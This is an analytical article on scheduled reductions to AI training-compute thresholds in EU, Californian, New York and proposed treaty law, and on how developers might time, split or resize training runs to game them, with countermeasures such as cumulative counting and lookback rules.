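# Strategic timing and gaming of scheduled changes to AI compute thresholds

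## Compute thresholds and three ways to lower them

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a legal duty or ban applies to an AI model or its developer. The European Union, California and New York have put such thresholds into law, and several draft treaties on AI depend on them. Researchers keep finding better algorithms, so the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls over time, a trend usually called algorithmic progress. Some years after a legislature sets a threshold, a developer can therefore train a model with the capabilities the legislature had in mind while staying below it. For this reason, some researchers want thresholds to be lowered over time.

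If a compute threshold falls by a known rule, developers can plan around it. They could rush a training run through before the change, split or relabel the run, lobby over the measurements that determine the next reduction, or keep a more efficient method secret. No law in force lowers a compute threshold on a schedule, so nobody has yet observed developers responding to scheduled reductions in these ways. The available evidence comes from other regulated fields and from reasoning about incentives.

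### What a threshold counts, and why regulators use it

The size of a training run is measured in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations the computers perform on numbers. One Nvidia A100 chip running for a week at its rated speed of 312 trillion operations a second performs about 1.9×10^20 FLOP, according to Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). At that speed, a run of 10^26 FLOP would occupy 10,000 such chips for about a year. In practice it would take longer, because language-model training typically achieves only 20% to 60% of a chip's rated speed, according to Erben, Negele and colleagues' *Training Compute Thresholds* (2025). Outside experts wrote that study for the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's science service.

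Developers can also work out the size of a run from its design, before they start it. The standard approximation is

C = 6 × N × D

where C is the training computation, N the number of the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers) active at each step, and D the number of tokens, or fragments of text, in the training data. Passing one token forward through the model costs about 2N operations, and passing the correction back costs about twice as much again, which makes 6N per token. For Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, Erben and colleagues get 3.8×10^25 FLOP from this formula and 4.06×10^25 from a fuller calculation, a difference of about 6%. So a developer knows fairly well in advance on which side of a threshold a planned run will land, and can choose N and D to land on the other side.

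The same predictability is one reason regulators like the measure. A government can ask for an estimate of a model's training computation before training begins, whereas nobody can test the model's abilities until at least part of the training is done. Training computation also roughly tracks capability. Scaling laws, which are regularities found by experiment, link more computation to fewer errors in a model's predictions, and fewer errors tend to go with broader abilities. Outside parties such as cloud providers can check the figure without seeing a developer's trade secrets. And because computation costs money, a high threshold exempts startups and university groups.

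A compute threshold is a crude measure of danger. Some models above it are harmless and some below it are not, and Hooker argued in 2024 that such thresholds may soon be obsolete. Heim and Koessler reply that this objection mistakes their purpose. They would use thresholds only as an initial filter to decide which models deserve a closer look, and would choose safeguards based on tests of what a model can do. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in a George Washington University law journal, takes the same position and adds that any threshold needs a mechanism for updating it.

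### How algorithmic progress erodes a threshold

Suppose a law covers training runs above 10^26 FLOP because its drafters worried about what models of that size could do. As algorithms improve, a later developer can get the same abilities from a smaller run that the law doesn't cover, and the largest run below the threshold produces a more capable model each year. The speed of this change is disputed. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates that the computation needed falls between threefold and sixtyfold per year. Further training of a finished model, called post-training, adds to the effect. Heim and Koessler cite work in which post-training improved capabilities as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training computation would have.

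Erben and colleagues note that the industry's leading developers have tended to use efficiency gains from better algorithms to train larger models rather than to shrink their training runs, and that the training computation of notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. If this pattern continues, a fixed threshold will keep covering the most advanced models but miss those of followers, who use newer methods to match last year's capabilities with less compute. Whether that matters depends on the threshold's purpose, which is also at the root of most disagreement over raising or lowering it.

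Cheaper chips are a separate issue, though legislators sometimes conflate the two. They let more developers afford a training run of 10^26 FLOP, but they do not change what a model trained with that much compute can do.

### The law as of December 2026

The United States set the first government compute threshold to take effect, in President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. The order required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations and directed the Secretary of Commerce to update the figure regularly. President Trump revoked the order when he took office.

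The EU presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, which gives the text as consolidated on 27 July 2026, still has 10^25. A provider whose model is above the threshold may try to show that the model poses no systemic risk, and the Commission may designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

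Article 51(3) obliges the Commission to amend the threshold by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, "when necessary, for these thresholds to reflect the state of the art". The article lists algorithmic improvements and hardware efficiency as examples of relevant developments. It sets no date or formula for amendments and does not specify whether the threshold should rise or fall. The Commission included a review in its priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which relies on a press report of an internal note. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged an update and that the Commission had not committed to one.

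The American state laws set the threshold ten times higher. New York's RAISE Act, as amended and signed by Governor Hochul in March 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its heavier duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Both figures match those in California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. Neither state adjusts these figures automatically. California's Department of Technology must advise the legislature every year, starting on or before 1 January 2027, on whether and how to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, as the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* sets out. New York's new oversight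 office must produce reports from January 2028 and may recommend changes to the law in them.

One bill in Congress includes a way to update the threshold, but only upward. The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte drafted in July, would also set the threshold at 10^26. An Under Secretary of Commerce would review it at least every two years and could raise it by regulation, with the change taking effect at least 180 days after publication. The official would have to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, but could not lower the threshold under this provision even after concluding that better algorithms had made smaller runs dangerous.

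### Three designs for a falling threshold

Heim and Koessler distinguish fixed thresholds that a regulator revises from thresholds that change according to a rule. Their examples of the second kind track the largest known training run, so they rise over time. A threshold meant to track a given level of capability has to fall as algorithms improve, and there are at least three ways to design one.

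**Fixed schedule.** The legislature writes the reductions and their dates into the law in advance. If T0 is the starting threshold and h the time in which the threshold halves, then after a time t the threshold is

T(t) = T0 × 2^(−t/h)

Suppose the threshold starts at T0 = 10^26 FLOP and halves every h = 8 months. It falls to about 3.5×10^25 FLOP after twelve months (an exponent of −1.5) and to 1.25×10^25 FLOP, an eighth of its starting value, after twenty-four months (an exponent of −3).

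A real law would apply the formula in steps, because a threshold that changed every day would be a nuisance to comply with. With yearly steps, the threshold stays at 10^26 FLOP for a year and then drops to 3.5×10^25. Each drop is a cut, and the run sizes between the old and new thresholds are the affected band, where the cut changes a run's legal position. A run the size of Llama 3.1 405B's, at 3.8×10^25 FLOP, lies just inside the first band. If the law instead halved the threshold every eight months, it would fall to 5×10^25 at month 8 and 2.5×10^25 at month 16, and the same run would stay exempt for four months longer than under yearly steps. The law must also name a cut-off event, such as the start of training, its end or the model's release, to determine which threshold applies to a run that straddles a cut.

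A schedule needs no measurement after it is adopted. But h is a forecast, and without later measurements to correct it, the schedule can drift away from the facts. Erben and colleagues observe that algorithmic breakthroughs tend to arrive suddenly, and a smooth curve fits sudden changes badly.

**Re-estimated index.** Here an agency measures, at each review, how far algorithmic progress has gone since the last one, and divides:

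next T = current T ÷ g

The quantity g is the measured progress since the last review, so g = 2 means that developers now need half as much computation for the same capability. If g is 2.83 every year, the index gives the same thresholds as the schedule above, because dividing by 2.83 each year is the same as halving every eight months. If the agency measures g = 2 in the first year, the threshold falls only to 5×10^25, whereas it falls to 2.5×10^25 if the agency measures g = 4.

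Errors carry forward because each review starts from the result of the last. An agency that measures 2 each year when the true figure is 2.83 will have a threshold of 2.5×10^25 after two years, double the level that true progress would justify, and the gap will widen until somebody corrects the base. Measurement is also hard, and Erben and colleagues call experiments on algorithmic efficiency at the scale of the largest models prohibitively expensive.

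**Reproduction cost.** The law names a reference model and ties the threshold to the cheapest known way of matching it:

T = a × C

C is the least computation now known to produce a model as capable as the reference model, and a is a multiplier that the legislature picks. Existing laws cover runs "greater than" the threshold, so with a = 1, a developer who copies the most efficient known method uses exactly the threshold amount and is not covered. Covering that developer requires a to be below 1. The lower a is, the more efficient a new method can be and still be covered.

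Because C is the lowest figure anyone has demonstrated, it can only fall, and it falls in jumps. If the reference model took 10^26 FLOP and nobody demonstrates a method that uses less compute for eighteen months, the threshold stays the same throughout. One credible demonstration can then lower it by most of an order of magnitude. This design doesn't require an estimate of average industry-wide progress, but it does depend on somebody revealing the more efficient method.

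The table sets the designs beside each other for the worked example, with one case of mismeasurement and one of late discovery.

| Design | Start | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule, h = 8 months | 10^26 | 3.5×10^25 | 1.25×10^25 |
| Re-estimated index, measured progress 2.83 a year | 10^26 | 3.5×10^25 | 1.25×10^25 |
| Re-estimated index, measured progress 2 a year | 10^26 | 5×10^25 | 2.5×10^25 |
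| Reproduction cost, a = 1, cheaper method known only in year two | 10^26 | 10^26 | 1.25×10^25 |

If progress were steady and information perfect, the choice between the three designs would hardly matter. They differ in the information they use after adoption. The schedule uses none, the index uses an agency's estimate, and the reproduction-cost design uses the single best demonstration. Developers hold much of this information.

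### Whether thresholds should fall at all

Erben and colleagues would normally raise the threshold. They recommend that the EU move it from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP because the current threshold covers too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. Their projections of how many models would exceed 10^25 between August 2025 and August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007, a spread that makes it hard for a regulator to plan its staffing. They think the threshold should single out the ten to twenty most advanced models for scrutiny, and should rise with the largest training runs, which grow four- to fivefold a year.

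They accept that smaller training runs will later produce capabilities that once required an enormous one. They would deal with that spread by other regulatory means and lower the threshold only as a "last resort", because a lower threshold would also cover many older systems. They allow that regulators could be forced to lower it if algorithmic efficiency improves faster than training runs grow. Even then, they expect complications, such as having to exempt models based on when they were developed.

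Other proposals aim to halt or restrain AI development. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes a treaty led by the United States and China that would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Some existing models already exceed the upper limit, including DeepSeek-R1, which the paper puts at about 4×10^24. The parties could change the limits later, and the paper warns that models at the limit will be more capable, perhaps much more, by the time the treaty takes effect. Barnett, who co-wrote the paper with colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, writes that the threshold must come down if developers can train catastrophically dangerous models below it.

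None of these proposals contains a timetable. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes an earlier draft treaty by Miotti and Wasil that would have states meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the threshold. Scher and colleagues would also slow the threshold's erosion by restricting research into better algorithms. To the extent that these restrictions worked, the threshold would need fewer cuts.

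Starting from 10^26 FLOP, the two positions produce thresholds that differ by a factor of 128 after two years. A threshold that rises fourfold a year with the largest training runs reaches 1.6×10^27, while the falling threshold in the worked example reaches 1.25×10^25. Much of the gap arises because the two sides use the threshold for different purposes. A regulator who wants early sight of the newest models needs a threshold that stays near the top of the field as it advances, while a treaty that aims to prevent a certain capability needs one that tracks the compute required to reach it. The EU's wording is closer to the first purpose, since it defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, and Heim and Koessler read it as referring to a group that changes over time.

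The underlying disagreement is about whether a given capability stays as dangerous over time. Heim and Koessler point out that societies adapt, and that AI may help defenders as much as attackers, so they treat the pace of algorithmic progress as only an upper limit on how fast a threshold might need to fall. They add that better algorithms strengthen the case for lowering the threshold, because smaller runs become dangerous, but also the case for raising it, because more small developers come within its reach and the burden spreads. Barnett worries about harms that leave no time to adapt. A model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a few, and once it exists no state can prove to another that it has deleted every copy. If that is right, other ways of dealing with the spread of capabilities would come too late, at least for the most dangerous ones.

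Thresholds can only be lowered so far, because as the computation needed to break the rule shrinks, more people can break it and they are harder to find. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) argues that the search for hidden facilities is where enforcement fails first. Satellites reliably detect sites above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. Barnett concedes that if a single consumer graphics card were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model, limits on computation would probably be unworkable.

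### Reporting duties, bans and the motive to game

How hard a developer will try to stay below a threshold depends on what happens above it. Let K be the cost of complying with the duties that begin at the threshold, and let V be how much more the developer's preferred run is worth than the best run it could do below the threshold. If crossing the threshold only triggers duties, a developer should spend no more than K on avoiding it, because it can always comply instead. If crossing is forbidden, avoidance is worth up to V.

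Under the New York law, K looks modest. A large developer must publish a safety framework, issue a report before deploying a new model, and report serious incidents within 72 hours. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. The larger penalty is 0.6% of the revenue at which the heavier duties begin. Much of the burden also falls on the developer rather than on each model. A company with one model above the line has already written its framework, so keeping the next model below the line saves it little. A company approaching the line for the first time has more to gain from staying below it.

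The EU's duties are heavier. Providers above the line must notify the Commission, evaluate their models, reduce systemic risks and secure the model against theft. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to inspect models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. Because the Commission can shut a model out of the market, V also matters to a provider that expects to fail. But staying under 10^25 protects a provider only partly, because the Commission can designate the model anyway.

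A developer's calculation is very different when the threshold bans training runs instead of triggering reporting. In the worked example, a developer might plan a run of 5×10^25 FLOP. If the threshold triggers reporting, the first cut means the run must be reported, and the developer loses K. If the threshold is a ban, the run is lawful until the end of the first year and unlawful after that, and each later cut moves the threshold further below it. The approval tier in Scher and colleagues' treaty falls between these two cases, because approval can be slow or may never come.

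Developers therefore have the strongest motive to game thresholds under the proposals that most need those thresholds to fall. These proposals would also require far closer monitoring of developers than any present law does, with inspectors in data centres and a register of chips, which would make it hard to train in secret above the limit. Such monitoring would do much less to prevent conduct that stays within the rules, such as starting a training run a month early, arguing for a lower value of g, or withholding an efficient method until after a review.

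## Rushing training runs before a threshold falls

The most direct way to exploit a scheduled cut is to finish a training run before it takes effect. Most developers would gain nothing from this, because the date matters only for runs between the new threshold and the old one. At the first yearly cut in the worked example, those are runs between 3.5×10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. The law exempts smaller runs and covers larger ones regardless of the date.

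### Yearly and monthly cuts

The band can contain dozens of models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) estimates that about 30 publicly available models exceeded 10^25 FLOP in April 2025 and 2 exceeded 10^26. That puts about 28 in the tenfold range through which the threshold in the worked example falls in a little over two years. The paper's median forecasts for the end of 2028 are 165 and 81, which would put about 84 in that range. These are running totals of released models, so they are a better guide to how many existing models a lower threshold would cover than to how many developers would rush to train before the change.

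A legislature could follow the same schedule in monthly steps of about 8%, with the first cut lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 9.2×10^25 FLOP. Each cut would affect a narrower band of run sizes, but over a year as many developers would have a reason to hurry as under a single yearly cut. Suppose developers complete twelve runs a year in every 2.83-fold range of sizes, spread evenly, and each could finish two months early. A yearly cut gives two of them a reason to hurry, those due to finish a run in the band in January or February. Under monthly cuts, a developer that finishes two months early faces a threshold two steps higher, and two steps span a sixth of the yearly band. Since developers complete one run a month in a range as wide as the yearly band, an average of a sixth of a run each month falls within those two steps, which is again two a year.

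The smaller steps make rushing less worthwhile. A developer whose run would be just above a new monthly threshold can stay exempt by cutting at most 8% of the run's computation, and will usually lose less by doing that than by rushing. After a yearly reduction in the threshold, a developer planning a run of 10^26 FLOP would have to cut 65%.

Smaller steps also limit how capable a rushed model can be. A schedule that matches algorithmic progress is meant to hold the capability of the largest exempt run constant. Between yearly cuts, the threshold stays fixed while methods improve, so by 31 December a run of just under 10^26 FLOP can produce a model that would have taken 2.83×10^26 FLOP at the start of the year. With monthly cuts, this gain in effective compute never exceeds 9%.

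### What it costs to hurry

Consider a run of 6×10^25 FLOP, which is exempt until 31 December and covered from 1 January. Scher and colleagues rate an Nvidia H100 chip at 989 trillion operations a second. At 40% utilisation, one chip performs

989×10^12 × 0.4 × 86,400 ≈ 3.4×10^19 FLOP a day

and the whole run needs about 1.75 million H100-days. If the developer starts on 1 November with 14,600 chips, training takes 120 days and ends on 28 February. To finish by 31 December it has only 61 days and needs about 28,800 chips.

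The number of chip-days is the same in both cases, so a developer that can double its cluster without losing efficiency pays little more for the computation itself. The difficulty is getting 14,200 more chips for two months. Buying them would cost about $440 million at the 2025 price given by Scher and colleagues, about $500,000 for sixteen. Renting them or borrowing them from other projects would be far cheaper, if enough were available. Lost efficiency would add to the cost. If utilisation dropped to 35% on the larger cluster, the developer would need about 32,900 chips in total and 250,000 extra chip-days. Those chip-days would cost $12 million at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour.

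The developer could instead keep its 14,600 chips and start on 3 September, 59 days sooner. According to Erben and colleagues, developers typically settle a model's architecture one to three months before training and run scaling experiments, which test a design at small sizes, two to six weeks before. Unless the whole project began earlier, the developer would have no time for the experiments and less time for the design work. It would also miss two months of algorithmic progress, which at the worked example's rate would get about 18% more out of the same run.

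In this case, the developer would gain nothing by stopping the run early. After 61 days on 14,600 chips, it would have done about 3.05×10^25 FLOP, and a run of that size in the new year would not cross the new threshold.

Whether rushing a run is worthwhile depends on what the threshold triggers. Twelve million dollars is four times the largest penalty in New York's law, and a developer facing only reporting duties would probably comply. Companies with the most chips can rush most easily, but they have the least reason to, because their larger models probably bring them under the law already. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s, while xAI's Memphis site reached 100,000 in July 2024, according to Erben and colleagues. A company with 100,000 chips can move 14,000 to an urgent run, whereas a company approaching the threshold for the first time has few to spare.

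A ban removes this mismatch. After the cut, the largest lawful run is 3.5×10^25 FLOP, less than 60% of what the developer planned, and no paperwork can make a larger run legal. A company with a large stock of chips therefore has both the means and a strong reason to hurry.

### Start, end or release

The calculation so far treats the end of training as the cut-off event, but other choices give very different answers. The table shows the same run on 14,600 chips, with 60 days of testing added between the end of training and release.

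| Cut-off event | Planned date | Time to make up | Latest start without extra chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 1 November | none | 31 December |
| End of training | 28 February | 59 days | 3 September |
| Release | 29 April | 119 days | 5 July |

If the start date of training determines which threshold applies, this developer doesn't need to hurry. The rule prevents a run's legal position from changing halfway through, after the developer has committed money to it. It is also the easiest rule to abuse, because a developer planning a run for the spring could begin in December on a few hundred chips with a half-finished design and add the rest of the cluster later. To limit this, legislators could require a developer to have done a set share of the computation by the deadline. A quarter of this run would be 1.5×10^25 FLOP, which would take 14,600 chips 30 days.

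The end of training is harder to bring forward, but the developer decides when training has ended. It can call a model finished on 31 December and describe whatever follows as an update. Erben and colleagues add that some developers may move to continuous training, where a model has no clear start or end date.

Release is the hardest cut-off event to bring forward and the easiest for a regulator to observe. Using release instead of the end of training doubles the time this developer has to make up, so it is the stronger rule against rushing. But the 60 days of testing are the easiest to cut, so a rule meant to bring more models under scrutiny could lead to some being released with less testing. Release is also too late a cut-off for a ban, because the model already exists by then and its developer can use it internally without releasing it.

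### Banking a base model

Before a cut, a developer can also train a base model just under the current threshold, say 10^26 FLOP, and store it. After the cut, it can improve the model through post-training runs far smaller than the new threshold. The post-training estimates that Heim and Koessler cite suggest the gains could be large. The tactic works only if the law counts each run separately. If the law adds up the computation across all phases, the first update would bring the stored model above the new threshold.

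The stored model stays ahead longer when the threshold is cut less often. With yearly cuts and progress of 2.83 times a year, a new run of 3.5×10^25 FLOP will not match the stored base model until the end of the following year. With monthly cuts, the lead lasts about a month.

A schedule that overestimates progress makes banking much more attractive. Suppose the threshold falls by a factor of 2.83 a year while methods improve only twofold. Each year the best lawful new model is weaker than the last, so no new model trained under the limit catches up with the stored one. If the threshold is a ban, a developer that foresees this has a strong reason to train as large a model as it can before the first cut. The government could not easily correct the mistake afterwards because, as Barnett argues, it is hard to prove that a model has been deleted.

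### Early buying of trucks and chips

For AI training runs, this is still a prediction. Erben and colleagues warn that predictable reviews may lead developers to time their work strategically, but they give no example. Outsiders would struggle to spot one because developers rarely report how much compute they use for training. There is better evidence from equipment buyers who knew that a rule would soon make the equipment more expensive or harder to get.

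Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins (2017), in *Anticipation and Environmental Regulation*, studied sales of heavy trucks in the United States before the 2007 emission standards. Those standards cut the permitted soot from new engines by 90% and nitrogen oxides by more. Manufacturers and analysts expected surcharges of $7,000 to $10,000 on trucks that could cost well over $100,000. Using monthly sales from 1991 to 2015, they estimated expected sales from economic output, the oil price, the year and the season, then compared actual sales around the date of the rule with that estimate. In the seven months before the rule, buyers took about 4,450 more trucks a month than expected, 31% of average monthly sales. In the seven months after, they took about 5,200 fewer a month. The two effects are statistically indistinguishable in size, which suggests that buyers moved their purchases without changing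 the total.

It seems well established that buyers hurried to purchase trucks before the rule, but how many did is much less certain. With other window lengths, the estimate for the months before the rule ranges from about 2,200 to 7,400 trucks, because oil prices were also moving sharply. The dating is a bigger problem. Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins place the start of the rule in July 2007, so their seven-month window opens in December 2006. But Truckinginfo's *2007 truck market buy lease or wait* (2007) described buyers who had already shifted purchases from 2007 into 2006, and cited analysts' estimates of about 55,000 early purchases. NADA, the American vehicle dealers' association, cites a survey that put the figure at 104,077. Dealers have an interest in a high number, and Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins criticise the survey's method for leaving out economic output and oil prices.

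Truck buyers do not always rush to beat a new standard. Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins found no surge before the 1998, 2002 and 2010 standards comparable to the one before the 2007 standards, although they cite earlier work that found production about 20% higher in the six months before the 2002 rule. They suggest that the 2007 standards stood out because they cost the most and required unfamiliar technology. An industry commentator in Truckinginfo's *Environmental group says no evidence of truck prebuys* describes another rule that prompted no early buying because the new trucks saved about 2,900 gallons of fuel a year. AI developers also have some reason to wait, because better algorithms make later training runs more efficient. If the threshold brings only modest duties, the gain from waiting could outweigh the benefit of an early run.

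Under a ban, the truck model implies the opposite. Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins reason that a truck bought just before the rule earns a windfall, because higher truck prices keep later competitors out and freight rates rise. Firms therefore keep buying early until competition from the extra trucks eliminates the windfall. A model trained just before a ban would be similarly protected from competition, since no rival could lawfully train a new one of the same size. The analogy breaks down because early truck purchases reduced later ones, whereas a model rushed through training before a ban might otherwise never have existed.

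A closer example is the rush to buy AI chips before US export controls tightened. In April 2025 the US government began to require a licence for exports to China of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier controls. Chinese companies had expected the restriction. According to KrASIA's *ByteDance Alibaba and Tencent stockpile billions worth of Nvidia chips*, those three companies placed rush orders worth more than $12 billion for about a million H20s, roughly a full year's supply, and asked for delivery by the end of May if possible. Liu, in *Nvidia Faces Dilemma After Chinese Firms Rush to Order $16 Billion*, reported that Chinese companies ordered at least $16 billion of chips in the first three months of the year. Many of those chips never arrived. Nvidia (2025) recorded $4.6 billion of H20 sales in the quarter before the licence rule took effect, and could not ship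 a further $2.5 billion.

Some of this demand was unrelated to the controls. KrASIA notes that Chinese demand for computing power had surged after the success of the AI developer DeepSeek, and nobody has estimated what the companies would have ordered without the controls. But an executive at a Chinese technology company told the outlet that every major firm had been stockpiling. They did so because they expected an official date, even though none had been announced, so keeping a timetable secret will not necessarily prevent a rush.

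Chip supply limits what developers can achieve by rushing. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that state-of-the-art chips are hard to stockpile. The H20 is a weak counterexample, because KrASIA puts its computing power for training at about a tenth of an H100's. Truck makers could build more trucks when buyers hurried, but if several AI developers tried to double their clusters in the same November, they would mostly bid against each other for the same chips. Yearly threshold cuts make this more likely because they give every developer in the band the same deadline.

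### Exemptions for existing models

Legislators often spare products already on the market, which rewards early release. The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but Article 111(3) of the Act as adopted in 2024 gives providers until 2 August 2027 to comply for models they placed on the market before that date. Because the Commission could not fine providers of general-purpose models until 2 August 2026, a model released in July 2025 gained only about one year free of enforceable duties over a model released a month later. The EU gave similar relief in 2026. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline records that certain providers of content-generating systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to meet a transparency rule.

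These provisions tie the exemption to release, and they expire. An exemption without an end date would be much more valuable, particularly under a ban. *Grandfathering with Anticipation*, an economics paper on markets for rights to emit or extract, examines the extreme case, in which firms expect to receive free rights in proportion to their past use. Firms race to use more before the market opens, and total use in that period is higher than it would have been without any planned regulation. A treaty that let each developer keep whatever it had trained by a certain date could have the same effect on training runs.

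Abolishing the exemption for existing models would end the rush to train early but would also bring many older models under the law. Erben and colleagues foresee an exemption based on development date, which would spare those models, but developers exploit this kind of exemption when they rush a training run. For reporting duties, a compromise like the EU's looks workable. Existing models above the new threshold would come under the law after a fixed period, perhaps with lighter duties, so developers would gain only a delay by training early. This compromise would be less useful under a ban, because the developer would already have the model when the exemption expired.

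### Lookback rules and phased duties

A lookback rule applies the new threshold to runs completed during some period before the cut. A four-month lookback would cover the run that finished on 31 December on 28,800 chips. But if the schedule is published and the lookback has a fixed length, a developer who knows the rule will aim for 31 August instead, so the lookback has the same effect as an earlier cut.

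A lookback can work when the cut comes as a surprise, because it can then reach back to the day of the announcement. A temporary freeze has the same effect. In January 2026 RTÉ carried a report that Beijing had told Chinese companies to suspend orders for Nvidia chips, to discourage them from stockpiling before it decided on access. A government reviewing a re-estimated index could freeze new runs in the band while it decided. It could not do this for a fixed schedule, because developers would have known the dates for years.

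To prevent early buying, Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins recommend phasing in new standards or giving credit for early compliance. For trucks, a phase-in splits one large price rise into several small ones. Lowering a compute threshold in small steps would not quite have the same effect, because a run that crosses the threshold takes on every duty at once. Phasing in the duties themselves would be closer. In the first year after the threshold falls, developers might only have to declare runs between the new and old thresholds, with safety evaluations and security requirements following in the second. That would reduce what a developer gains by finishing a run just before the change. It would not help with a ban, which cannot be partly applied.

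### Limits on improving older models

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues classes any further training of a model created before the treaty takes effect as post-training and limits it to 10^23 FLOP, a tenth of the limit for new runs. As of mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, and developers had published the weights of many of them. The treaty sets the lower limit because governments cannot stop people from using those models but can try to stop anyone from changing them substantially.

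At 40% utilisation, 10^23 FLOP is about 2,900 H100-days, or three days on 1,000 chips. For a stored base model trained with 6×10^25 FLOP, it is one six-hundredth of the original training compute. This rules out the most compute-intensive post-training but not methods that need little compute. Erben and colleagues name compute-efficient post-training of existing base models as one of two developments that could undermine compute thresholds altogether, though they saw no sign of it in 2025.

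The limit also changes what a developer would rush. If the treaty restricts improving a model after the deadline, it would make sense to finish post-training before then and store the finished model, which people could still use. The pressure to rush might even grow, because developers would have to fit both phases of training in before the treaty takes effect.

Later cuts would be easier to police. Under the treaty, medium-sized runs need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and either side could refuse a run that a developer had obviously hurried to beat a reduction. The treaty's authority can also lower the limits immediately for thirty days if delay would pose a security risk, which leaves developers no time to rush a run.

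A law with scheduled cuts could adapt the rule by resetting it at each cut. Further training of a model made before the cut would count as post-training and be limited to, say, a tenth of the new threshold. In the worked example, a developer with a stored model of 10^26 FLOP could add at most 3.5×10^24 FLOP after the first cut and 1.25×10^24 FLOP after the second. The limit would have to apply to all later updates of a model combined, or a developer could avoid it by splitting the training into small updates.

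## Splitting, resizing and relabelling training runs

A developer that misses a deadline can still avoid the new threshold by reducing the computation that the law attributes to its model. It might plan a slightly smaller run, divide the training among phases or companies that the law counts separately, describe new training as a change to an old model, or have its model learn from a larger one whose training is not counted. Developers can do all of this openly, whereas secret training breaks the rule under any definition and only monitoring can uncover it.

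The usual remedy is to count cumulative compute, which is the total computation used for every training phase and contributing model that the rule includes. Regulators and researchers disagree about what to include.

### Sizing a run to fit

After the first yearly cut in the worked example, a run the size of Llama 3.1 405B's would slightly exceed the threshold, at 3.8×10^25 FLOP against 3.5×10^25. Its developer could bring it under the threshold by cutting the training data by 8%, from 15.6 trillion tokens to 14.4 trillion.

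Measurement error gives developers more room to stay below a threshold. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which are not binding but guide its enforcement, a provider may use any method that it judges accurate to within 30% of the figure it reports. A provider could therefore report 9.9×10^24 FLOP in good faith for a run that used 1.28×10^25. It may also base its estimate on either chip use or the model's design. When Erben and colleagues compared the two methods across 23 estimates, the results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. They recommend requiring providers to report both figures and use the geometric mean, so that nobody could pick the lower one.

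A 30% error matters little if the threshold stays fixed for years. But a threshold that halves every eight months falls by about 8% a month, so the EU's margin equals about three months of cuts. A law with monthly cuts would need much more precise measurement, or many developers could not tell whether they were above the threshold.

### Splitting a run between phases or companies

If a law counts each training phase separately, a developer can save a half-trained model and call the rest of the training a new phase. This adds almost no expense, because the computation is the same. A run of 9×10^25 FLOP needs no split while the threshold is 10^26, but it needs three parts once the threshold falls to 3.5×10^25 and eight at 1.25×10^25. Separate counting would therefore let developers avoid the lower thresholds by relabelling parts of a run. Cumulative counting would prevent this, because the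 total is 9×10^25 FLOP however many parts there are.

The EU, California and New York all count compute cumulatively. The Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after its large pre-training run starts, including updates after release, as work on the same model. California's threshold of 10^26 operations covers the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). New York copied this definition almost word for word.

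The revoked US executive order was less clear because it did not specify whether fine-tuning counted, as Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) pointed out in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*. A developer could have trained a model using less compute than the threshold, continued training it with a further amount also below the threshold, and argued that neither stage was large enough to report.

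Cumulative counting requires somebody to measure the model again after each update. For this reason, Heim and Koessler recommended in 2024 that regulators concentrate on the large pre-training run. This left out little of the total when later phases used little compute. Erben and colleagues estimate that supervised fine-tuning of Llama 3.1 405B took about 1% as much compute as pre-training, but that post-training took about 20% of the compute for DeepSeek's R1 model.

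Developers could also split a run between companies. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes treating all legal entities in a formal partnership as one developer. The Commission similarly holds a company responsible for a model that someone else develops on its behalf. Neither approach clearly covers two companies that cooperate without an agreement, for instance if one publishes a half-trained model and the other finishes it.

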